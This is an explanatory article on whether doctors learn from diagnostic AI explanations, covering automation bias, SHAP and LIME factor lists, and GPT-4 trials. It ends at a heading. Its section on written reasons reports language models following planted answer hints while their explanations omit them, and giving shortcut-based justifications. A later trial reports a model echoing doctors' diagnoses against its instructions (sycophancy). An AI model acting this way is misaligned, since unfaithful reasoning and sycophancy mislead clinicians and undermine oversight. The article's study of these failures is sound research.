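# Do doctors learn from the reasons an AI model gives for a diagnosis?

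## What does a model show a doctor, and what would count as learning from it?

A diagnostic AI model is a computer program trained on the scans, test results or records of past patients to estimate what is wrong with a new one. Many of these programs also show reasons for their answers. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), researchers have mostly proposed showing reasons to help doctors trust the software by the right amount, and so to bring it into wider use. Testing whether doctors also learn from the reasons, meaning that they diagnose better afterwards without the software, requires a different kind of experiment.

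Suppose a radiologist opens a chest scan that shows a small spot on the right lung. The software labels the spot as probable cancer, with a probability of 78%. The label and the probability are the recommendation, which does not include reasons. The explanation is anything else on the screen that accounts for the recommendation, and it can take several forms.

A factor list names the features of the patient that counted for or against the recommendation, often with weights. In many systems, a separate calculation produces these weights after the model has given its answer. Here the spot's ragged edge and the patient's years of smoking might raise the probability of cancer, while the spot's small size lowers it. A heat map colours the parts of the image that influenced the model most. The radiologist may feel reassured if the colour falls on the spot, but has reason to question the answer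 if it falls on a rib. Other systems show past scans that resemble this one, with the diagnoses those patients turned out to have. A ranked list of diagnoses (cancer 78%, old scar 12%, infection 7%) is only partly an explanation, since it gives the alternatives but no grounds for them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write a chain-of-thought explanation, which sets out in sentences the steps from the findings to the diagnosis. Counterfactuals, which are rarer, show a small change to the case that would have changed the answer, such as a smoother edge.

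Experimenters have tested some of these forms far more than others. Of the 82 healthcare user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 58 used explanations that pick out the important features, including factor lists and heat maps. Examples appeared in 14 studies, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. In medical imaging, 37 of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) scored image regions or features by importance, and 20 used one heat-map technique, Grad-CAM. Language models are newer to this research. Only 3 of the 45 experiments collected in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used one, and the search for that review ended in May 2025.

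### Accuracy, reliance and automation bias

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a doctor or machine correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom they correctly clear. The review *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* includes counts from a study by Cao and colleagues that show why both measures are needed. Local radiologists caught 25 of 76 patients who had the disease (33%), and the software caught 70 (92%). Among 3,629 patients without the disease, the radiologists cleared 3,604 (99%) and the software cleared 3,431 (95%). The software therefore found 45 more patients with the disease but raised 198 false alarms, compared with 25 for the radiologists.

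Accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, can hide such a difference. On the same counts, the radiologists' accuracy was about 98% and the software's 94%, although the radiologists missed two thirds of the people who were sick. When a disease is rare, calling nearly everyone healthy gives high accuracy. Accuracy is a fairer summary when disease is common, as it is in the sets of cases often used in experiments on doctors. Assisted accuracy is the share of cases a doctor gets right while seeing the model's output, and unaided accuracy is the share the same doctor gets right without it.

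Neither version shows how the doctor used the advice. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A doctor who always agrees with a model that is right 85% of the time will score 85%, which may be well above what she would score alone, but she will also repeat all of the model's mistakes. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to look separately at the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong.

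Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It can lead a doctor to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to overlook something because no alert came up (an error of omission). In an experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no alerts, so the presence of the system had made them less watchful. *Black Box Warning* cites a case in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, a quarter of the time, and a tenth of cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

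*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system as conditions that make the bias worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal, and people are least likely to catch an error from a system that has usually been reliable. A better model may therefore not solve the problem, because it is wrong less often and gives doctors less practice in doubting it.

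### When a doctor and a model beat both

A doctor using a model may do better than the doctor alone and still do worse than the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "augmentation" for a pair that beats the human alone, and "synergy" for a pair that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that the paper cites, people sorting pictures of birds got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%, which is synergy. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%, which is augmentation without synergy.

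*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains why augmentation is a weak test when the AI is better than the human. The human can improve just by agreeing with the AI every time, so it is unclear why the human is needed, except for legal or ethical reasons. Synergy requires that the human and the AI make different mistakes and that the human can tell when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

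The first condition is often met. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI with an emergency physician on 1,232 chest X-ray findings confirmed by CT. The AI detected 73% of them, the physician detected 62%, and at least one of the two detected 90%. But the 90% is a calculation that counts every finding either one detected, and the same rule would also combine their false alarms. In practice, a doctor has to decide case by case whose reading to accept. Across 106 experiments in many fields, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs outperformed the human alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better partner alone. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a similar pattern in healthcare, where gains over the clinician alone are common but gains over both partners are rare.

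### The tool effect and the tutor effect

All the measures so far concern a doctor who has the model in front of her. They leave out how well she does after it is taken away. For example, a doctor might read 70% of a set of scans correctly on her own and 82% with the model's output on the screen. If researchers then took the model away and gave her new scans of the same difficulty, she might score 70%, 75% or 66%.

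The doctor's 12-point rise in accuracy, from 70% to 82%, is the tool effect, which is the gain from having help during the task. The tutor effect is the change in her unaided accuracy caused by having used the model earlier. If she scores 70% again without the software, the tutor effect is zero. A hospital that keeps the software running may be content with that, but its doctors will be no better at reading scans when it fails, and no better at catching its errors.

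If she scores 75% without the model, the tutor effect is 5 points. She has learned something from the sessions, perhaps to give more weight to a ragged edge. The other 7 points of her improvement still depend on having the model. If she scores 66%, the effect is minus 4 points. She reads worse than before she used the model, possibly because she has stopped searching the whole image and waits for a prompt. If the drop persisted and came from relying on the model, it would be deskilling, the loss of a skill she once had, but a single poor session could just as well be due to fatigue.

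The three histories are identical up to the point where she scores 82%. A study that stops there measures the tool effect, but even a large gain across many doctors would not show which ending would have followed.

### What a test of learning needs

A test of the tutor effect has to give the doctor new cases, to check whether her skill carries over to other patients. If she sees the old scans again, she may score well by remembering the answers. She also has to work without seeing the model's recommendation or explanation.

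The study also needs a comparison group that reads the same cases, with the same feedback, but without the model. Doctors improve with practice, especially when somebody tells them the correct diagnosis after each case, so a rise from 70% to 75% proves little by itself. Suppose the comparison group goes from 70% to 74% (the figures are again invented). The tutor effect is then the difference between the two rises, 5 minus 4, or one percentage point. To attribute the effect to the explanation, the researchers need a further group that sees the model's recommendation without reasons, since a doctor can learn from a correct answer alone by working out what led to it.

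Ideally, doctors are tested after a delay, because what they learn has to last if it is to help future patients. A score taken ten minutes after the last assisted case may reflect a rule of thumb that the doctor forgets by the following week. The test also needs many doctors. A doctor whose true accuracy is 70% will, by luck alone, score anywhere between about 61% and 79% on most sets of 100 scans. One doctor's gain of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, and only an average over many doctors can detect a real gain of that size.

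Researchers often compare doctors with and without AI using a crossover design, which is poorly suited to studying learning. Each doctor reads cases both with the model and without it, with a gap between sessions, called the washout period, to let the effects of the first session fade. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes such designs as typical of diagnostic experiments. A washout is sound practice for measuring the tool effect, but it is meant to remove whatever the doctor carries over from the model, which is what a study of learning needs to measure.

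Some studies have better designs. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), a set of experiments on judgements about food, reports immediate benefit and learning separately, each as a change from a pre-test. One version showed people an explanation, such as the fact that avocados are a significant source of fat, but no recommendation. The hypothesis was that people who must reach the answer themselves will process the information and retain some of it. In medicine, an experiment with lung scans has measured both immediate benefit and learning.

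### What researchers have measured instead

Much of the research on explanations measures doctors' opinions of them. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured understanding, the most common measure, and 17 of those relied only on users saying that they understood. About 30 measured trust, 23 measured performance, and 2 measured reliance, meaning willingness to hand the decision to the machine. The dental literature is even thinner. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that 54% of studies reported no formal review of the explanations by clinicians, and only 26% had people read cases or assess the model's output in a structured way.

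Asking people what they think of an AI's explanation is a poor substitute for testing how well they perform with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people judged the nutritional content of meals with an AI's help, and the kind of explanation they preferred did not predict how well they did. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists' actual understanding of six kinds of AI output often differed from what they believed they had understood. More trust in a model is an improvement only where that trust is warranted, but few studies test this. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 used self-reports, 17 looked at behaviour and only 6 checked whether trust matched the model's correctness.

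The evidence is better among larger experiments. Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 clinicians, and 73% of these measured performance, while 44% measured attitudes. Only one of the 45 studies followed clinicians' use of a model over time, and it lasted two weeks. Strong and colleagues found that deskilling was rarely discussed in their 140 studies and that nobody had tested it systematically by following doctors forward in time. Studies that measure performance also may not measure learning. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define performance as how well a person does the task while using the system, and their long list of properties that researchers have measured includes nothing about what the person can do afterwards.

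## Where do the factors on a model's list come from?

What a doctor could learn from a factor list depends on what its numbers measure. Some models are simple enough to read directly. If a model adds two points for age over 70 and one for smoking, the sum shows how it reached its result. A deep neural network, known as a black box, may combine its inputs through millions of numerical settings, and nobody can trace by eye how they led to one patient's risk. Its factor list is calculated after the recommendation, so researchers call this kind of explanation "post hoc".

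Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the list of factors as a small model. It has a starting value and one number for each factor, and their sum approximates the original model's prediction for a given patient. The paper introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which calculates each factor's number with a formula from game theory.

### Sharing out a prediction

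The Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes how the idea carries over to predictions: each feature of the patient is a player, and the prediction is the payout. To find one feature's share, imagine supplying the patient's features one at a time, in some order, and recording how far the prediction moves when that feature comes in. The movement depends on which features came in earlier, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the share of feature *i* is

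$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the full set of features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. *f(S)* is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the square brackets give the change in the prediction from adding *i* to *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

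Most models cannot run when values are missing from a patient's record, so SHAP defines *f(S)* as the model's average prediction across patients who share the known values. When no values are known, *f(S)* is the average prediction across all patients, which is called the baseline.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that a patient with an infection will die, using only age and blood lactate, a substance that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. The baseline risk is 10%. One patient is 84 and has high lactate. Her predicted risk is 20% with only her age known, 30% with only her lactate known, and 60% with both. Two features can come in two orders:

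| Order | Points added by age | Points added by lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 40 (from 20% to 60%) |
| Lactate first | 30 (from 30% to 60%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The list on the doctor's screen would show age at +20 and lactate at +30, which together make up the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%. But age alone adds only 10 points and lactate alone only 20. The other 20 points appear only when the two occur together, which statisticians call an interaction. Averaging over both orders gives half of the interaction to each factor, and the doctor cannot see this from the list.

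A different model could produce the same list without any interaction between age and lactate. If the risk were 30% with age known, 40% with lactate known and 60% with both, age would again receive 20 points and lactate 30. A doctor might conclude from the list that high lactate adds 30 points to anyone's risk. She would be right about the second model, but in the first, lactate adds 20 points when age is unknown and 40 at age 84. She would therefore underestimate its effect in patients like this one and overestimate it in most others. Some software can estimate interactions separately. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes one example, Tree SHAP, which does this for models built from decision trees.

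Lundberg and Lee chose the Shapley formula because it is the only way to divide a prediction among the model's features that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must receive nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The shares can meet all three conditions even when the model is wrong about the patient.

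In practice the numbers are also estimates. The number of possible groups doubles with every added feature, and 30 features make more than a billion groups, so the software works from a sample. A common shortcut fills in the unknown features from other patients' records as if the features were unrelated. This can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant woman of 84, and the model's predictions for them affect the real patient's list.

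### Factors that predict without causing

A feature can change a model's prediction without playing any part in the disease. Suppose the model's inputs include whether a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the bloodstream. Doctors order it when a patient looks worryingly ill, so patients with the order on record die more often, and the model learns the association. A list with "blood culture ordered: +12" near the top would describe the calculation correctly, but a doctor would be wrong to read it as a fact about infection, since cancelling the test would not make the patient safer. The doctor who ordered the test might also take the high risk as independent support for her worry, even though her worry led to the order that helped raise it.

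*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a real model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that did well at first but failed on outside data. It had been relying on traces in the images of which X-ray machine took them, and one machine served an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. An accurate explanation could have shown the developers what to fix, but a trainee who took it for a lesson about pneumonia would have learned nothing true about lungs.

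*To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may assume a causal link when an explanation rests only on correlation. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but agree that explanation techniques generally do not provide evidence of cause and effect. The techniques show how a model behaves, which has a causal meaning only if the model itself is causal.

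### Why two methods can rank the factors differently

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is another common way of producing a factor list. It creates slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs each through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in that sum become the list. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), for a patient at low predicted risk of heart disease, the absence of chest pain during exercise had a weight of −0.13, the type of chest pain −0.02, and a flat segment on the heart tracing +0.19. Unlike SHAP values, LIME weights need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, so a doctor cannot use the total to check whether something is missing.

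SHAP and LIME can rank the same factor differently for the same patient, even when both work as intended. For example, the risk a model predicts might rise steeply with age until 80 and then level off. For a patient of 88, SHAP compares the prediction with the average over all patients, many of them much younger, and puts age near the top of the list. LIME tries ages close to 88, where the predicted risk barely changes, and puts age near the bottom. A doctor might wrongly learn from the SHAP list that risk keeps rising with age after 88, or from the LIME list that age has little to do with the disease.

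The list also depends on the choice of baseline. If the hospital compared the infected 84-year-old with intensive care patients, whose average risk might be 40%, only 20 points would be left to divide among the factors, and their order could change.

Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four datasets in which the median rank correlation between methods that people often treat as interchangeable was below 0.5 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The paper explains that many of these methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which ranks factors over a whole loan dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's list. Doctors may therefore do better to read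 a list as a set of relevant factors than as a ranking.

A single method can also give different lists for the same patient, which is more worrying. LIME can do so because it draws its altered patients at random. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested another source of instability by comparing models that received a continuous feature, such as age, as an exact number with models that received it in bands. Switching to bands changed SHAP's value for age by more than the method's own random variation in all six conditions tested. In up to 94% of cases, a SHAP value changed greatly although the predicted class stayed the same. However, the ranking of factors hardly changed, and rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than switching to bands did.

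Researchers can check a method by applying it to a model that people can already read. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* applies SHAP to a regression model of readmission or death after hospital discharge, and reports that the SHAP values were not close to the model's known coefficients. Some gap is expected, because for a simple linear model Lundberg and Lee's formula multiplies each coefficient by the distance between the patient's value and the average. A strong risk factor therefore gets a SHAP value of zero in a patient who is average on it. A doctor who took that zero to mean that the factor is harmless would make the same mistake as with age at 88.

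### Written reasons from a language model

A language model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of what is already there. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it, while reasons written first may have shaped it but did not necessarily do so. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between a plausible explanation, which convinces its reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A doctor can judge from her own knowledge whether an explanation is plausible, but *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that finding out whether it is faithful requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

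Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam dataset. Each model answered in up to five steps and had to quote the passage of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

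*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), a preprint, reports a similar test of six older or smaller models on 150 questions. Each model listed clinical concepts as reasons for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one by one. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a malformed heart vessel. Removing the facial features left the model's answer unchanged, while removing the heart defect changed it. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, ranging from 13% for one model to 33% for another. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited.

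The models may have used more of the factors they cited than these low figures suggest. A doctor who used five signs to diagnose pneumonia would probably keep her diagnosis if one of them were hidden. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on influence, because it misses steps that work together. Bolla and colleagues found that a smaller share of cited concepts mattered for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), which they call a paradox. They suspect that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But the same problem affects this comparison, because a correct answer may have more evidence behind it, so that losing one item makes less difference. Chance could also make the figures too high, since the models sometimes changed their answers when they got the same question twice.

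Afolabi and colleagues got clearer evidence by adding a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. A doctor reading an explanation that didn't mention the hint would have found medical reasons for an answer that came largely from it. The test is limited because the hint was blunt, models are trained to follow instructions, and the keyword search could have missed subtle mentions of the hint. In another test, always putting the correct answer in position B in the worked examples had almost no effect on the models' choices.

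*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable, arguing that language models' explanations of themselves do help to predict their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

If a model reaches the right diagnosis by a shortcut and then gives an unfaithful rationale that describes the disease correctly, a student can still learn from it as she would from a textbook. But the rationale will not help her predict when the model will fail, because it leaves out the shortcut.

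### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

According to Cinà and colleagues, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations may be useful for studying a model in general, but not for an individual case. The doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation for a particular patient makes sense, and has to fall back on unsupported intuition.

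If a heat map highlights the spot in the lung, the radiologist still does not know whether the model responded to the ragged edge, the size or something she would not recognise as a feature. The map may also highlight the wrong area. The 2026 paper *Position* cites a study of chest X-rays in which all seven heat-map methods tested did significantly worse than radiologists.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes the critics' point that explaining how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is true. Even if the blood culture list described the calculation exactly, it could still be a poor reason to treat this patient. Many critics would instead rely on careful testing of the model, which *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls the "Validation View". According to the Schwartz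 Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi has said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a patient's glucose level or body mass index means something by itself and a single pixel doesn't. If the list shows that a test result lowered the predicted risk, and the doctor finds that result alarming, she has a specific reason to distrust the prediction. This answers the problem of unreadable image regions well, but it helps less with telling cause from correlation, since a doctor may know what glucose is and still not know why it added 12 points. Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between testing and explaining. They think every model should be tested, and that explanations can help developers discard an implausible one before it reaches a trial.

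Hatherley and colleagues defend models' explanations by comparing them with doctors' own. The reasons doctors state often do not match how they reached their judgements, yet their colleagues rely on them anyway. An approximate explanation can be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the model's output would change with different inputs. This could fail in cases like the lactate example, where two models with the same list would give different predictions for the next patient. Trials are needed to test whether explanations help in practice.

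Writers on ethics also disagree about whether models must be explainable. Of the 44 papers reviewed in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 17 argued that explainability is ethically required and 27 argued that it is not, though some of the 27 limited this to certain contexts.

### Models that are readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem by not using black boxes for such decisions. Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong.

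An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in the data, so a separate explanation model could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would think the original model used race when it did not.

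Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate than readable models on structured data, such as a table of ages, test results and diagnoses. Many people accept black boxes because they expect that extra accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms were at most 1% apart in performance, and being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data. A readable model also makes it easier for a doctor to account for information the model leaves out. If a scorecard omits a patient's recent fall, for example, she can see that and allow for it. With a black box, she may not know whether the risk estimate already takes the fall into account.

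Accuracy is the main point of dispute. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if nobody can read it. *Stop comparing spells*, which favours readable models, considers an invented case in which a readable model catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and a black box catches 85%. It argues that such gaps often arise because too little effort went into the readable model. That may be true of many tables of patient data, but a hospital that had both models would still have to choose between them. Rudin's evidence is weaker for scans, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains, though she argues that some kinds of readability can be built in without losing accuracy.

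Readable models may also need explaining. According to *No silver bullet*, people who inspect a decision tree or a list of rules by eye can find correct reasons for a result, but they often include features that made no difference. The paper recommends computing the smallest set of features that is enough to determine the result.

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) applies the same idea to diagnostic models. If a model flags every patient who is over 80 and has high lactate, those two facts guarantee the flag whatever else is in the record, and the explanation lists only them. This partly answers Rudin, because the explanation is incomplete but exactly true of the model. Sonna and Grastien use such explanations to check whether a model can reach a positive diagnosis without the symptom that doctors consider decisive. If it can, they count the case as misaligned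 with clinical reasoning, even when the diagnosis is correct.

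## Do doctors diagnose better with a model than alone?

To test whether a model improves doctors' diagnoses, researchers give it to some doctors, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' answers to the same cases. The most informative trials also score the model by itself. Researchers have run such trials with language models since late 2023.

### The first GPT-4 trial

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians, about half of them still in training. One half of the group could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading chatbot model, as well as their usual references, such as Google and the medical encyclopaedia UpToDate. The other half had only the references. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases described real patients but had never been published, so they could not have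 been in GPT-4's training data.

For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored the answers out of 19. The findings were worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2. The scores therefore mostly reflect written reasoning, and a score of 75% does not mean that a doctor diagnosed 75% of the patients correctly.

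The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer, but the 95% confidence interval (0.7 to 2.8) also included no effect.

The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the cases three times without a doctor, and its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, although the interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because there were only three runs on six cases. The doctors in the GPT-4 group had access to the same model for an hour, but it barely improved their scores.

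### Why the doctors gained so little

Goh and colleagues' main explanation is prompting, the way a user words a request to a language model. For the model-only runs, they had refined a set of instructions and submitted each case in full with its questions. The doctors received no such instructions. Eight of the 50 had never used a chatbot of this kind, and six had used one only once. A doctor who asks GPT-4 what causes a lacy purple rash asks a much narrower question than one who pastes in the whole case.

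If prompting was the problem, experienced users should have gained more. Doctors who used chatbots more than once a month did score 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others scored half a point lower. But each group was small and both confidence intervals included zero, so this is only weak evidence that experience with prompting made a difference.

The doctors may also have seen the right answer and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this among the proposed explanations, along with anchoring (the tendency to stay close to one's first idea), but notes that the trial tested none of them. The explanation matters because better prompts would not help a doctor who dismisses a correct suggestion.

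An experiment in which doctors did not prompt the model themselves gives some idea of how they respond to advice. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) built PULSE, a system that combines a language model tuned for medicine with a search of the scientific literature, and tested it on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. PULSE put the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 23% for residents. One senior specialist reached 66%, but the difference from PULSE could have been due to chance.

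Five junior specialists then read PULSE's output and diagnosed the cases again. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. They also sometimes replaced their own answer with a wrong one. PULSE's leading diagnosis was wrong in 43% of cases, so not every uncorrected mistake means that a doctor ignored correct advice.

### Treatment decisions

Goh's group got a different result when it asked doctors to decide what to do for a patient. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues assigned 46 physicians to use GPT-4 plus their usual references, and another 46 to use the references alone. *Nature Medicine* published the final version as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*.

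Such questions often have several reasonable answers. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre spot in the upper lung, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while a further scan may suit one who wants to avoid an invasive procedure. For each of the five written cases, a panel of experts listed many points that a good answer might include. Nobody was expected to cover every point, so a score of 40% was not a fail.

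Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and doctors without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as doctors using it, though the data are also consistent with a difference of 7 to 9 points in either direction. Doctors using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without it.

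Some questions in the treatment trial were diagnostic, such as what the spot in the lung might be, and on those the doctors with GPT-4 scored 56.8%, against 45.8% for the others. The contrast with the first trial is therefore not simply that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that the two trials may have had different results because of the task, the information available, the scoring or the way doctors used the chatbot.

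Scoring could plausibly explain why the two trials' results differed. The graders in the treatment trial gave credit for every reasonable point and deducted nothing for wrong ones. Language models write at length, and Goh and colleagues accept that the assisted doctors may have scored higher just by writing more. The diagnosis trial asked for three diagnoses and at most three next steps, which left less room for padding. Doctors also had less to gain from GPT-4 on treatment, where it scored 8 points above unassisted doctors, than on diagnosis, where it scored 18 points above them.

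### A system that compares its answer with the doctor's

In their first paper, Goh and colleagues suggested that a chatbot might help more if it pointed out findings that did not fit a diagnosis. Several of them then worked on a system that does this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested it with 70 American physicians (39 residents and 31 fully trained doctors) between December 2024 and January 2025. Almost all worked in internal medicine.

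The system was GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions and no retraining. Because the instructions were built in, the doctor only had to paste in the case. The system then listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It put its own analysis beside the doctor's in a table showing who had proposed each diagnosis and the main evidence for and against it. The doctor could question the system before submitting her final answers.

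The researchers compared two ways of using the system. In one group, 27 doctors saw the system's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered with ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the system, read its response and either kept or changed their answers. The six cases and the 19-point scale were the same as in the first GPT-4 trial.

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references. They scored 82% when they answered first and then used the system, a gain of 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6), and 85% when they used the system first, a gain of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference between the two orders could have been chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. The system alone averaged 87% (median 89.5%), which was higher than the doctors' score in either order, but not by a statistically significant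 margin.

Much of the improvement was in the final diagnosis and the next steps, which together were worth 4 points. Among doctors who answered first, this part of the score rose in 52 cases after they consulted the system, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Perfect scores on this part rose from 61 to 88. Doctors who saw the system's answer first scored 8.9 points higher still on these decisions. Overall, the system helped most by making very poor answers rarer.

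The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who went on to use the system, so their 7-point gain includes any improvement they would have made by taking a second look at the case. The doctors who saw the system first are compared with other doctors. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the written critiques from that of the list of diagnoses.

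Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement on the 2024 result to the design of the custom system. This is reasonable, since GPT-4 alone had not improved on these cases (89.5%, against 92% before) and unaided doctors scored about the same in both trials. But fewer doctors in the newer trial had never used generative AI (6 of 70, compared with 8 of 50 in the earlier trial), which could also have contributed. Nobody has compared the custom system with plain GPT-4 in the same experiment.

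The order of work also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, but in only 3% when the model had. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. They link this to sycophancy, a tendency of language models to agree with their users. A doctor who answers first may therefore mistake a partial repeat of her own diagnoses for an independent second opinion. Asking the model first avoids that problem but makes the doctor more likely to anchor on the model's answer.

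### Certified software that saved time

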